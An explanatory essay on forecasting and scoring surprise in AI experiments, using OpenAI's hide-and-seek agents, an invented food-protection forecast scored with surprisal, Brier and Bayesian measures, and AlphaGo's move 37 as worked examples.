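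### How the settings changed the number of strategies

The six strategies emerged in one version of the environment, trained with one set of settings. Fewer stages appeared when the researchers removed the walls or reduced the random variation between games. These changes alter the game itself, so a forecaster who read a description of the arena could take them into account. Other settings that have nothing to do with the rules of hide-and-seek had equally large effects.

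One of these was batch size, the amount of experience collected before each adjustment to the policy. OpenAI trained agents with several batch sizes and recorded how long they took to reach the fourth stage, ramp defence. Agents trained with larger batches reached it in much less time. Increasing the batch size beyond 32,000 made little difference to the number of games needed, but agents trained with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 never reached ramp defence within the number of games allowed.

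The agents' progress also depended on what the value function could see. PPO trains the value function alongside the policy to predict how much reward an agent will receive, and uses the predictions to identify which actions turned out better than expected. In the main experiment, the value function had access to everything in the arena during training, including objects and agents hidden from the agent it was evaluating. The policy still had to act on what its own agent could observe. When the researchers hid the same information from the value function, progress stopped at the third stage, with seekers learning to use ramps but hiders never learning to take them away.

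The prediction "hiders will learn to lock the ramps" is therefore true of some versions of this experiment and false of others that look identical on screen. A forecaster might give it 95% with large batches and 5% with small ones, but not be told which the team will use. If both seem equally likely, the forecaster should answer 50%, and a reader would think they knew nothing about the subject. To record what the forecaster knows, the question has to specify the batch size, the value function and the number of games, as well as the rules.

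OpenAI also trained agents in this environment with no reward for hiding or seeking, rewarding them instead for reaching situations they had seldom visited. These agents moved objects around without any apparent purpose, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. So a forecaster who looked only at the boxes, ramps and available actions, without knowing the reward, would not have had enough information to predict even the second strategy.

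Other groups have since rerun or modified the experiment. *SRL* describes four stages in its runs of the original environment, ending with ramp locking. In *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023), Kamal, Niazi and Afzal let the agents fly. Running, chasing and fort building appeared again, though the researchers stress how hard it is to reproduce learned strategies from published descriptions. In *AgentGarten* (2026), one hider and one seeker take turns acting, see the world through generated first-person images, and start with general knowledge rather than from nothing. These agents picked up ramp tricks without the tens of millions of games that the 2019 agents needed, and in one case a seeker carried a ramp over a wall.

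The early strategies seem to persist despite quite large changes, so a forecaster could now predict them in a new version with some confidence, though largely from knowing the 2019 results.

### Before which run?

Training in the hide-and-seek project began several times, so no single point counts as "before training" when asking what the designers expected. The paper's contribution notes mention environments that preceded the published one, and some of the final rules exist because of what agents did in those earlier attempts.

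The −10 penalty is the clearest example of a rule the designers added after agents did something unplanned, though it looks like an ordinary part of the design in the published rules. According to *AI Finds A Way*, the first builds of the playground had no boundaries. Baker told Synced that hiders tried to leave the game area until the researchers applied a penalty. Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's list of surprising behaviours, adds that without the penalty hiders would in rare cases take a box and run with it endlessly.

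Hiders also discovered that if they pushed a ramp into a corner, it could pass through the walls and disappear, leaving the seekers with nothing to climb. Seekers discovered that they could launch themselves by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Yi Wu, another co-author, told Synced of such exploits, "Before it happens, you never know." He said the team watched the agents play, noticed the odd behaviour and tried to fix the physics.

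Each time the team repeated this loop, they changed both the environment and what they knew about it. For example, before the first build, the designers might have given the hiders a 2% chance of learning to run away. After seeing it happen, they might have given it a 50% chance in another run under the same rules, and close to zero in a run with the penalty in place. All three would be forecasts of the same behaviour, made by the same people before training.

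Fort building may have a similar history. According to Synced, the hiders first learned to push boxes into doorways to keep the seekers out of their room, and they took the ramp inside with them. As the environments became more complex, they built separate forts out of long boxes. Quanta Magazine reports that the designers predicted forts, but the published statements don't show whether they did so before any agent had moved a box or after watching agents barricade a room. The report would be correct either way, but a forecast made after watching them would be much less impressive, because it would take little foresight to predict that agents in a larger arena would barricade themselves too.

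Because the team fixed exploits as it noticed them, its choices also affected which surprises the paper presents as strategies. The team repaired some exploits but left the force rule alone, so box surfing became the fifth strategy. If they had changed the rule when they first saw a seeker ride a box, the paper would probably have described four strategies, ended where the designers expected, and mentioned surfing, if at all, in a list of glitches with the vanishing ramps. Two of the six stages were surprises, but the whole project produced at least five, including the runaway hiders, the vanishing ramps and the launches, and there may have been more that nobody thought worth mentioning.

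### Two outside reactions

Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI firm Nnaisense who had not worked on the project, told Quanta Magazine that he doubted the work was very useful. He questioned whether the result was surprising, since AI systems had already found new strategies in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and he saw no groundbreaking methods in it. Igor Mordatch, who had worked on the experiment at OpenAI, replied that hide-and-seek was different because the agents had room to keep developing. In his view, they went beyond learning to win a game and taught themselves to make their own tools.

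The two men were describing the result at different levels of generality. Jaśkowski was making a broad claim, roughly that agents trained by large-scale self-play will find strategies nobody taught them. After Dota 2 and StarCraft II, an outside specialist could well have given that claim a 95% probability. Box surfing is one such strategy, but the claim doesn't make it likely, and Jaśkowski did not say he would have predicted seekers riding on boxes. He also gave his opinion after the results were out.

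Mordatch's reply is mainly about why the result matters. A predictable result can still be important, so his argument could succeed even if someone had listed every strategy beforehand. He also describes the agents' behavior generously. They arranged boxes into shelters, which is a kind of construction, but the designers had supplied the ramps and the boxes. Danny Lange, another outsider and then a vice president at the games company Unity Technologies, was more impressed than Jaśkowski by how quickly the agents learned to use tools. Yet he wondered whether they would ever invent a ladder, which suggests that he too distinguished between using existing objects and making new ones.

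With two outsiders reacting in opposite ways, it is impossible to say what the field expected. Neither had given an estimate before the experiment.

### What a forecast sheet could have settled

Suppose that each of the seven researchers had filled in a dated sheet before the first run of the final environment. The sheet would have listed the settings and a limit of 500 million games. Each researcher would have divided 100% probability among six answers for how far the contest would have gone by that limit: no use of objects, shelters, ramp use, ramp defence, a way for the seekers to beat locked ramps, and something else. They would also have listed the earlier runs they had watched.

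These sheets would have shown whether the team had predicted ramp use or was just unsurprised when it appeared. They would also have shown whether "originally believed" meant 55% or 99% confidence, and whether all seven members shared the belief. A second sheet, filled in at 150 million games, would have shown whether the team believed from the start that ramp defence was the last stage, or grew more confident of it while nothing new was happening.

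The probability given to the fifth answer would have been especially informative. Box surfing falls under that answer even if no one had imagined a seeker on a moving box. A researcher who gave it 40% would have thought the seekers might well find some way round the locked ramps, and would have been surprised only by the method. One who gave it 1% would have thought the hiders had almost certainly won for good. Either researcher could have said, as Baker did, that the team was not expecting box surfing.

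The sheets alone would not have shown whether box surfing was foreseeable. Seven low probabilities from people who had built the environment together might mean that the strategy was hard to predict, or that they had all overlooked the same line of code. The team would have needed outside forecasts to tell which. A single experiment also could not show that a low probability was a mistake, because events with a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty. To judge that, the team would have needed sheets from many runs, including those without surprises, and an agreed way of scoring them.

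## Scoring a forecast, with the food-protection game as the example

To measure surprise from a forecast, judges first decide which of the listed outcomes the agents produced. A formula then turns the forecast's probabilities into a score. The formula takes seconds to apply, but the judges' decision can be difficult, as a lesser-known experiment from the hide-and-seek project shows.

### The fort that the hiders did not build

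In an appendix, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes a version of the game in which the hiders have to protect food from the seekers. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort over the food, which was a natural guess because the hiders in the main game had learned to make shelters out of boxes. Instead, the hiders set a corner trap, in which they pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers still couldn't move, then boxed them in.

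As with the main game, the researchers reported their expectation after the result and did not say how confident they had been. The appendix also doesn't give the number of random seeds, the starting values that make runs differ under the same settings. The researchers used three seeds for the main game. If they used only one for the food game, a run with another seed might have produced the fort.

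### Two scores for an invented forecast

No dated forecast for the food-protection game seems to exist, so this example uses an invented one. Before training, a designer assigns a probability of 0.60 to a large fort, 0.20 to several small forts, 0.15 to blocking the seekers without boxes, and 0.05 to anything else.

Surprisal is the logarithm of one over the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

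surprisal = log₂(1/p)

With logarithms in base 2, the unit is the bit. An outcome with a probability of one half has a surprisal of one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. If the judges decide that the corner trap was "something else", its surprisal is log₂(1/0.05), or 4.32 bits, slightly more than the surprisal of four heads in a row. A large fort would have had a surprisal of only 0.74 bits.

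The Brier score uses the whole forecast. For each outcome on the list, take the probability, subtract 1 if the outcome happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the sum of these squares. For "something else" it is

0.60² + 0.20² + 0.15² + (0.05 − 1)² = 1.325

and for a large fort it is

(0.60 − 1)² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.225

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast that put all its probability on an outcome that did not happen scores 2. The formula comes from Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he wrote that people had argued for more than half a century about how to check weather forecasts, partly because they could not agree on a scale of goodness.

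Both scores are proper: forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they actually believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. Many obvious rules are not proper. Suppose the designer earned points equal to the probability placed on the actual outcome. By the designer's own beliefs, the honest forecast would earn 0.425 points on average, but claiming to be certain of the large fort would earn 0.60.

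Under the Brier score, pretending to be certain costs more than it gains. The honest forecast has an expected score of 0.575, while a forecast of 100% for the large fort scores 0 with probability 0.60 and 2 with probability 0.40, an average of 0.80. An online text, *Scoring Rules*, rearranges the formula to show why. With the sign reversed, so that higher is better, the Brier score equals

2q − 1 − Σqⱼ²

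where q is the probability given to the actual outcome and the sum runs over every outcome on the list. The final term is a charge that grows as the forecaster concentrates probability on fewer outcomes. Under surprisal, false certainty is even more expensive, because an outcome with zero probability has infinite surprisal. A forecaster scored this way should never leave "something else" at zero.

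According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting website Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus, another forecasting website, uses the logarithmic score, which is essentially surprisal with the sign reversed. The Brier score penalizes one terrible mistake less, since it cannot exceed 2. Surprisal is better for studying surprise because it distinguishes sharply between small probabilities. Cutting the probability of "something else" from 5% to 0.5% and adding the difference to the large fort would raise the surprisal of the corner trap from 4.32 to 7.64 bits, but its Brier score only from 1.325 to about 1.47.

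### Surprise compared with what the forecaster expected

An improbable result need not be surprising. The mathematician Warren Weaver made this point in 1948 with a hand of thirteen cards dealt from a shuffled pack. *Distribution-Based Measures of Surprise for Creative Language* (Bunescu and Uduehi, 2022) explains that there are more than 635 billion possible hands, all equally likely. Any particular hand therefore has a surprisal of about 39 bits, but being dealt one surprises nobody, because some equally improbable hand was bound to come up.

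Weaver's solution was to compare the probability of what happened with the probabilities of the alternatives. *A surprising result about surprise index* (Cook, 2024) defines the index as the sum of the squares of all the probabilities, divided by the probability of the outcome that occurred. If every outcome is equally likely, the index is 1, however many outcomes there are. Cook's example of a surprising outcome is a randomly chosen person not having two legs. In the designer's forecast, the index is 8.5 for "something else" and 0.71 for a large fort.

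Excess surprise makes the same comparison in bits. Before the run, the designer can work out how much surprisal to expect on average by multiplying the surprisal of each outcome by its probability and adding the results:

0.60 × 0.74 + 0.20 × 2.32 + 0.15 × 2.74 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 1.53 bits

This average is the entropy of the forecast, a measure of how uncertain the forecast is. Subtracting the entropy from the surprisal of the actual outcome gives the excess surprise, an index the statistician I. J. Good recommended in 1956. For the corner trap, the excess surprise is 4.32 − 1.53, or 2.79 bits. The table gives the scores for every verdict the judges could reach.

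| What the judges decide happened | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Excess surprise (bits) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fort | 0.60 | 0.74 | −0.80 | 0.225 |
| Several small forts | 0.20 | 2.32 | 0.79 | 1.025 |
| Blocking seekers without boxes | 0.15 | 2.74 | 1.20 | 1.125 |
| Something else | 0.05 | 4.32 | 2.79 | 1.325 |
| Average the designer should expect | | 1.53 | 0 | 0.575 |

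A negative excess means the run surprised the designer less than expected. For the hand of cards, surprisal and expected surprisal are both 39 bits, so the excess is zero.

Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016), in *Balancing New Against Old Information*, describe the same difference as one between unlikely and unexpected events. In their example, colleagues are waiting to hear which of four candidates will become chief executive. One colleague strongly favours the first candidate, and another rates all four equally. Both give the second candidate a 25% chance. If the second candidate gets the job, the surprisal is two bits for both colleagues, but Faraji and colleagues' measure is higher for the one who had a favourite. Excess surprise ranks the two in the same order. The colleague with no favourite expected two bits whoever won, so the excess is zero. The colleague with a favourite expected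 less than two bits, so the excess is positive.

Bunescu and Uduehi provide some evidence on whether such corrections capture what people find surprising. They used language models to calculate how probable certain words were in context. The test included 400 headlines that people had made funny by changing one word and 268 unusual metaphors, mixed with a larger number of ordinary words from the news. Plain surprisal picked out the creative words at least as well as any of the measures like Good's, which the researchers had expected to do better. Combining the two kinds of measure worked best. Headlines and metaphors are very different from training runs, but the result is a reason to report surprisal as well as excess surprise.

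Excess surprise is also unsuitable for ranking forecasters because it is not proper, so forecasters can lower their expected score by exaggerating their uncertainty. Suppose that the designer still believes the original probabilities but reports a more cautious forecast of 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15. Under the designer's real beliefs, the average surprisal rises slightly, from 1.53 to 1.68 bits, but the entropy of the reported forecast rises more, to 1.90 bits. The designer can therefore expect an excess of −0.23 bits instead of zero. It is safer to judge forecasters by surprisal or the Brier score, and to use excess surprise only to describe how far a result departed from an honest forecast.

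### How the outcome list changes the score

The figure of 4.32 bits assumes that the corner trap counts as "something else". A strict judge would agree, because the hiders built no fort and the remaining outcome, blocking the seekers, includes the words "without boxes". A more generous judge might say the designer had the main idea right, because the hiders dealt with the seekers instead of covering the food, and pushing a seeker into a corner does not require a box. Coding the trap as "blocking" lowers the surprisal to 2.74 bits and the Brier score to 1.125.

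The two judges watched the same agents and read the same forecast, but their scores differ by 1.58 bits because they chose different outcomes, one with three times the probability of the other. The judging rule therefore has to settle such cases before the run. For example, it could count any use of a box to confine a seeker as "something else".

The surprisal also depends on how the list divides up the possibilities. If the list had contained only "fort" and "no fort", the designer would have given them 0.80 and 0.20, and the corner trap would have had a surprisal of 2.32 bits. The same beliefs about the same behaviour can therefore produce a surprisal of 2.32, 2.74 or 4.32 bits, depending on the list and the judge. A team whose agents score 4 bits was not necessarily more surprised than a team whose agents score 2, since the first team's list may have been more detailed.

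Changing parts of the list that have nothing to do with the trap can still affect some of the scores. Suppose the designer had split "large fort" into six designs with a probability of 0.10 each. The surprisal of "something else" would still be 4.32 bits, because surprisal depends only on the probability of what happened. But the forecast's entropy would rise from 1.53 to 3.08 bits, which would cut the excess surprise from 2.79 to 1.24 bits. The Brier score would fall from 1.325 to 1.025. Bunescu and Uduehi ran into this problem with words. Readers of the phrase "an infestation of" strongly expect a pest, but there are so many words for pests that no single word has a high probability. This makes the entropy high, so Good's index understates how surprising it is to read "Congressmen" instead. They tried to correct for this by adding up all the word probabilities above some threshold and comparing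 the surprising word's probability with that total.

For training runs, designers can solve part of the problem by nesting the categories. Forecasters first divide their probability among a few broad outcomes, then divide each outcome's share among narrower ones. In the food-protection game, the broad outcomes might be "shelter the food", "restrain the seekers" and "anything else". Suppose 0.02 of the designer's original 0.05 for "something else" had been for restraining the seekers with boxes. The nested forecast would be as follows.

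| Broad outcome | Narrower outcomes |
|---|---|
| Shelter the food: 0.80 | Large fort 0.60; several small forts 0.20 |
| Restrain the seekers: 0.17 | Without boxes 0.15; with boxes 0.02 |
| Anything else: 0.03 | |

The strict and generous judges would now agree on the broad outcome, "restrain the seekers", which has a surprisal of 2.56 bits. Given that outcome, the chance that the hiders would use boxes was 0.02/0.17, or about 12%, which adds 3.09 bits. The total of 5.64 bits is the surprisal of an outcome with a probability of 0.02. The split shows that slightly less than half of the designer's surprise came from the hiders restraining the seekers, and the rest came from their use of boxes.

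Nesting doesn't help with behaviour that nobody thought to put on the list. The list also gives forecasters ideas. A designer who reads "restrain the seekers with boxes" may start to take it seriously, and the record will then show a belief that the list helped to create. One way around this is to ask forecasters for predictions in their own words, each with a probability, before showing anyone the list. After the run, judges who don't know who wrote the predictions compare them with a description of what the agents did. Hiding the names makes it harder for judges to favour a senior colleague or themselves.

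Hindsight bias could still affect these judges, because they have to know what happened to recognise a match. Once they know about the corner trap, a vague prediction such as "the hiders will interfere with the seekers early on" may look very accurate. The organisers could test for this by giving the judges several descriptions of what happened, only one of them real. If the vague prediction matches most of the false descriptions too, it deserves little credit. Two or more judges should also work separately, to show how often they disagree. In a case like the corner trap, where reasonable people differ, publishing both scores would be more honest than presenting 4.32 bits as an exact measurement.

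### One run and several seeds

Running the training again with different random seeds would show whether the corner trap was typical, but the original forecast of "a 5% chance of something else" is ambiguous across several runs. The designer could mean that each run has a separate 5% chance of going some unexpected way, or that there is a 5% chance that the rules contain a loophole, in which case every run would find it.

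After one run that ends in the corner trap, both designers have a surprisal of 4.32 bits. If runs with two more seeds end the same way, the designer who thought the runs were separate has a total of 12.97 bits. The designer who suspected a loophole still has 4.32, since after the first trap they would have expected the other two. Organisers who simply added up the surprisal of the three runs would wrongly give the second designer 12.97 bits as well.

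The form should therefore ask how many of the planned runs will end in each outcome, and how probable each number is. With ten seeds, a designer who thinks each run is like a separate roll of a die would put most of the probability on zero or one unusual run, while a designer who worries about a loophole that agents would find in every run would put 95% on zero and 5% on ten. Running extra seeds would also help the team learn whether the large fort they expected failed to appear by chance or because agents almost never build one under these rules.

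### Bad forecasts and bad luck

Even with a fixed list and careful judges, a score of 4.32 bits may reflect bad luck instead of a bad forecast, but it is still some evidence. Suppose that a reader is 90% sure that the designer's figure of 5% for unlisted behaviour is about right, and thinks that otherwise the true figure is 30%. The corner trap is six times as probable on the second view. By Bayes' rule, the reader's confidence in the designer should fall from 90% to

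(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.30) = 60%

That is a large drop, but the reader should still think it more likely than not that the forecast was sound.

Telling a bad forecaster from an unlucky one takes many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as predicted, so that outcomes given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. If the designer gives "something else" a 5% chance in each of twenty separate projects, and each figure is correct, there is a 64% chance of at least one such outcome, so one surprise is unremarkable. Four or more would happen only about 1.6% of the time, and would suggest that the designer regularly underestimates how often agents do something not on the list.

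This calculation assumes that the projects are independent. Forecasts for twenty seeds of the food-protection game would count for little more than a single forecast, because a designer who has overlooked one feature of the simulator will be wrong about all of them for the same reason. A team that builds two or three environments a year would need most of a decade to collect twenty separate projects, so it would have to pool forecasts from many people and projects. That would test the group's calibration, but individuals could still be overconfident or too cautious.

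Averaging excess surprise over many forecasts gives another check on calibration. The average should be close to zero if the forecasters are calibrated. It is positive when they are overconfident, because events surprise them more than they expected, and negative when they are underconfident.

A calibrated forecaster can still know very little. Suppose that hiders build a fort in 60 out of 100 projects. One forecaster says 60% every time and is perfectly calibrated, but can't tell one project from another. A second forecaster says 90% for 60 of the projects, of which 54 produce forts, and 15% for the other 40, of which 6 do. The second forecaster is also calibrated, and is far more useful for predicting what will happen in a particular project. With "fort" and "no fort" as the only outcomes, the first forecaster's average Brier score is 0.48 and the second's is 0.21.

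*Scoring rule*, an encyclopaedia article, divides the expected value of a proper score into uncertainty, reliability and resolution. Uncertainty, which is 0.48 here, is how hard the events are to predict for someone who knows only how often they happen. Reliability measures calibration error and is zero for both forecasters. Resolution is the improvement from telling cases apart. It is zero for the forecaster who always says 60% and 0.27 for the other, which accounts for the whole difference between their scores. Resolution is the main thing to look at when testing whether designers understand their own environments, because anyone with a record of past projects could learn to say 60%.

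### How far beliefs move

Surprisal measures how improbable a result was. A result can also be surprising because it changes people's minds, and the two do not always go together. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions of surprise from research on the brain and learning. It classes surprisal as a measure of mismatch between a prediction and an observation. Bayesian surprise is in a different category because it measures how much an observation changes a person's beliefs about how the world works.

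To calculate it, list the person's theories, with the probability of each before and after the result. For each theory, take the logarithm of the earlier probability divided by the later one, and multiply it by the earlier probability. The sum is the Bayesian surprise:

Bayesian surprise = Σ before × log₂(before / after)

If the result leaves every probability unchanged, the Bayesian surprise is zero.

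Three hypothetical designers all see the corner trap. Ana has watched thousands of runs under the same rules and knows that 5% of them end in the trap. Ben has never run the environment and has two theories. He gives 90% to the theory that seekers are hard to push, which makes the trap 1% likely, and 10% to the theory that they are easy to push, which makes it 41% likely. Overall, he too gives the trap 5%. Carla is evenly divided between one theory that makes the trap 90% likely and another that makes it 10% likely, so she gives it 50%.

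| Designer | Probability of the trap beforehand | Surprisal (bits) | Bayesian surprise (bits) | Probability of the trap in the next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 4.32 | 0 | 5% |
| Ben | 5% | 4.32 | 1.79 | 34% |
| Carla | 50% | 1.00 | 0.74 | 82% |

Ana saw a rare event but learned nothing from it. Ben thought the trap equally improbable, but after seeing it he is 82% confident that seekers are easy to push, up from 10%. Carla had thought the trap as likely as not, but seeing it still changes her beliefs. Ana therefore has higher surprisal than Carla but lower Bayesian surprise.

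The two quantities are related, but neither is enough to calculate the other. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that, when the environment's underlying rules do not change, Bayesian surprise equals the average surprisal of the result under each theory, weighted by how much the person believed that theory beforehand, minus the surprisal under the person's overall forecast. For Ben this is 6.11 − 4.32, or the 1.79 bits in the table. Calculating the 6.11 requires knowing Ben's theories and how strongly he held them, which a form that records only "5%" leaves out. Reports of Bayesian surprise should include the formula, because swapping the beliefs before and after the result throughout would change Ben's figure to 2.07 bits.

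Few designers could list all their theories of an environment, let alone say how likely each one makes every outcome. It is simpler to ask them for a second forecast after they have seen the result, this time for a new run with the same settings and a different seed. Ana would say 5% again, while Ben would go from 5% to 34%. Their first forecasts were the same, so only the second would show that Ben had learned something about the simulator that Ana already knew. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe a related measure, postdictive surprise, which compares people's predictions, rather than their theories, before and after an observation.

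## AlphaGo's move 37 and its stated probability

Nobody seems to have recorded a probability for the corner trap before training, but there is one for a famous move that the program AlphaGo played in the board game Go in 2016. A computer put the probability that a human would play the move at one in 10,000, so nobody's memory could have distorted the figure. Writers often quote it to show how surprising the move was, but it isn't the probability that AlphaGo would play it.

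### A stone on the fifth line

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. DeepMind, the London-based Google company that built AlphaGo, arranged a five-game match in Seoul in March 2016 against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo won the first game. In the second, on 10 March, it had the black stones and played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge as move 37.

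A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it toward the edge. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, says in *AI Finds A Way* that players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line. A shoulder hit on the fifth line lets the opponent take a wide strip of territory along the side.

Lee was out of the room, smoking, when a member of the DeepMind team placed the stone for AlphaGo. Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, a transcript of the 2017 documentary about the match, records the commentators' reactions. They variously thought the move was a mistake, called it bad without being able to explain why, and admitted that they couldn't judge it. According to Google Arts & Culture, one of them double-checked his screens for an error. When Lee came back, he thought for more than 12 minutes before replying.

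Fan Hui, the European champion, lost 5–0 to AlphaGo in October 2015 and then became an adviser to the team. When he saw the move, he wrote down "Here?!" *Learning to Play* (2026) quotes his commentary explaining why it made sense. The move helped White build territory on the right, but White was already so strong there that an invasion by AlphaGo would have gained little, so AlphaGo gave up less than it seemed to.

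The move did not decide the game. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a blog post from the week of the match, cites an expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. Lee later ran short of time and resigned after move 211.

### What had a chance of one in 10,000

After the match, Google announced that, according to its data, move 37 "had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". According to the film, the team got this figure after the professional commentators said almost unanimously that no human would have chosen the move. A team member looked inside AlphaGo to check, and its numbers were consistent with the commentators' view.

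The figure has changed in retelling. Google DeepMind now says the move had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used", which readers could easily take to mean used by AlphaGo. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on contests between people and game-playing programs, still gives the probability that a human would play the move, but puts it close to one in ten million.

A probability of one in 10,000 has a surprisal (the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability) of 13.3 bits, slightly more than that of a fair coin landing heads thirteen times in a row. One in ten million would be 23.3 bits. The 13.3 bits measure how unlikely the move was under a model of human play. Measuring the designers' surprise would require the probability they gave to AlphaGo playing it, and there seems to be no record of that.

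Their figure could have been very different. One of AlphaGo's creators said the team had no idea what moves the program would play. A designer who really had no idea might have spread probability evenly over, say, 50 reasonable-looking points, including the one AlphaGo chose. The surprisal would then have been 5.6 bits, and the excess surprise would have been zero, as with Weaver's hand of cards.

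Silver describes move 37 as something humans had not anticipated, but also says it "should come as no surprise" when systems that learn by self-play discover things unknown to humans. He may have been nearly certain that AlphaGo would play some strange and effective move without having any idea which.

### From human moves to winning moves

The figure almost certainly came from AlphaGo's policy network, a neural network that takes a board position and gives a probability for every legal move. Chris Maddison, a member of the team, told Nina Haikara, a writer for the University of Toronto, that DeepMind trained it to mimic the preferences of human experts. The original training data contained about 30 million moves from 160,000 games by strong amateurs on an internet Go server. For each position s in which a human had played the move a, training adjusted the network to increase

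log p(a | s)

where p(a | s) is the probability the network gave to that move. Apart from the sign and the base of the logarithm, this is the human move's surprisal. The training therefore made human moves as unsurprising as possible, on average, under the network's probabilities.

DeepMind then made a copy of this network and improved it through self-play, reinforcing moves that led to wins whether or not a human would have made them. DeepMind also trained a separate value network to predict the winner from a position, using games that the improved network played against itself.

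During a match, AlphaGo used a tree search, which tries out possible continuations and spends more time on the promising ones. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the continuations tried so far after that move, P is the probability that the human-trained network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The human games influence which moves the search tries first, but a move's bonus u shrinks each time the search tries it. After 999 trials, the bonus of a move with a human probability of 10% falls to that of an untried move with a probability of one in 10,000.

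In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey infers that the move must have had a very high Q to overcome such a low P, and asks how likely AlphaGo was to play it. Another training run might never have taught the program the move's value, but for the version that played in Seoul, the only remaining randomness was in the search. DeepMind could have estimated the probability by restarting the search many times from the position after move 36. If AlphaGo had played move 37 in 95 of 100 restarts, its surprisal would have been only 0.07 bits for a forecaster who knew this.

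The forecast would have been much harder before Lee played move 36. Fan Hui examined the data after the match and reported that the program had been predicting a different move. It found the shoulder hit only after move 36.

### How many such moves a game could contain

A typical position might offer 250 legal moves, and many of them may be very improbable for a human. If "rare" means a probability of no more than one in 10,000, the rare moves in one position can have a total probability of at most

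250 × 1/10,000 = 2.5%

Over 100 turns, the chance that a player who follows the network's probabilities makes at least one rare move is at most

1 − (1 − 0.025)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

The 92% figure is an upper bound. It assumes every legal move has the highest probability that counts as rare, which is impossible because the probabilities in a position must add up to 100%. If 250 rare moves had an average probability of one in a million, their total would be 0.025% per position, and the chance of seeing one in 100 turns would be about 2.5%. We can't tell from the published figure where the true chance lies between 2.5% and 92%, or whether it is even lower.

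A more useful number would be the total probability of all the moves in that position that were no more likely than AlphaGo's. If the total was 1%, a human would play something at least that unusual about once in a hundred such positions. DeepMind had the data to calculate this total, but Google's announcement gives only the probability of move 37 itself.

The announcement does include evidence that humans play rare moves. Lee won game four after playing a brilliant move 78, which Google also gives a chance of one in 10,000. If the rare moves in each position had a total probability of 2.5%, a human would almost certainly play at least one in the 516 moves Lee made during the match. If the total were 0.025%, the chance would be about 12%. Either way, a probability of one in 10,000 cannot by itself show that a move was beyond human players.

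A low probability doesn't show that a move was good, since most of the moves that experts never play are terrible. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses a score that accounts for quality. One component compares the probability that AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, gives the best move before searching with the share of its search that it then devotes to that move. If the share is much larger than the probability, the move looked poor at first but proved strong. The score also penalizes positions where the first guess was spread over many moves, much as excess surprise subtracts the forecast's uncertainty. But AlphaZero learned from self-play, so its first guess is not a model of human intuition.

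### Choosing the most striking move afterwards

The team looked up the probability of move 37 because the commentators had already found it astonishing. AlphaGo made 106 moves in that game and 517 in the match, and any of them could have become famous instead. In game one, a commentator called another AlphaGo move "kind of unthinkable" for a human.

A low probability is much less remarkable when the move was picked as the most unusual of many. Suppose that a program exactly imitating the human model had a 0.1% chance, on every turn, of playing a move at least as unusual as move 37. Its chance of playing at least one such move would be 10% in 106 turns and 40% in 517. The probability would not need this correction if someone had named move 37 in advance, but nobody did.

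The commentators also hadn't decided in advance what to look for. They might have singled out a sacrifice, a slow move in a winning position, or a stone in an odd part of the board. The result of the game may have affected their choice too. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, Demis Hassabis (2016) wrote that an early move in game five looked like a mistake but could have been a creative and effective new one. Some commentators first thought move 37 was a blunder, and people might now remember it that way if AlphaGo had lost game two.

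DeepMind could have avoided the problem by choosing a probability threshold before the match and counting every AlphaGo move that fell below it. It could then have compared that count with the same count for several hundred professional games. If 3% of AlphaGo's moves fell below the threshold and only 0.5% of professionals' moves did, that would be good evidence that AlphaGo played differently from people, and it wouldn't depend on which move the commentators singled out.

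### Who would win, and how

People did forecast the match result beforehand. Lee did not expect a close match and hoped to win 5–0 or perhaps 4–1. He had seen AlphaGo's October games against Fan Hui and doubted that the program could catch up with him in a few months. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reported that the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and the Go programmer David Fotland still predicted a win for Lee. Nature also collected predictions, which Scientific American published in *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* with a summary saying that experts thought Lee might still win. Hajin Lee, the secretary-general of the International Go Federation, gave the two sides equal chances.

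AlphaGo won 4–1. One of the two scores Lee had forecast was also 4–1, but with him as the winner. If Hajin Lee's equal chances had applied independently to each game, the actual score would have had a probability of 5/32, about 16%, and a surprisal of 2.7 bits. Most of the other forecasts named a winner without a probability, so they can be marked right or wrong but not scored in bits. Fan Hui guessed in the film that perhaps 99.999% of the Go community expected Lee to win very easily, but that is a share of people and doesn't show how confident any of them were.

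The DeepMind team had information that outsiders lacked. According to Coconote, Lee asked before the match how much the program had improved since October, and Hassabis would say only that it had become significantly stronger. Maddison told Haikara that internal tests had given the team confidence in its chances. But the film shows team members worrying about weaknesses they had not managed to fix, and Google later wrote that the 4–1 result surprised DeepMind too. Dated forecasts from the team and from outsiders would have shown how much the internal tests helped in predicting the result.

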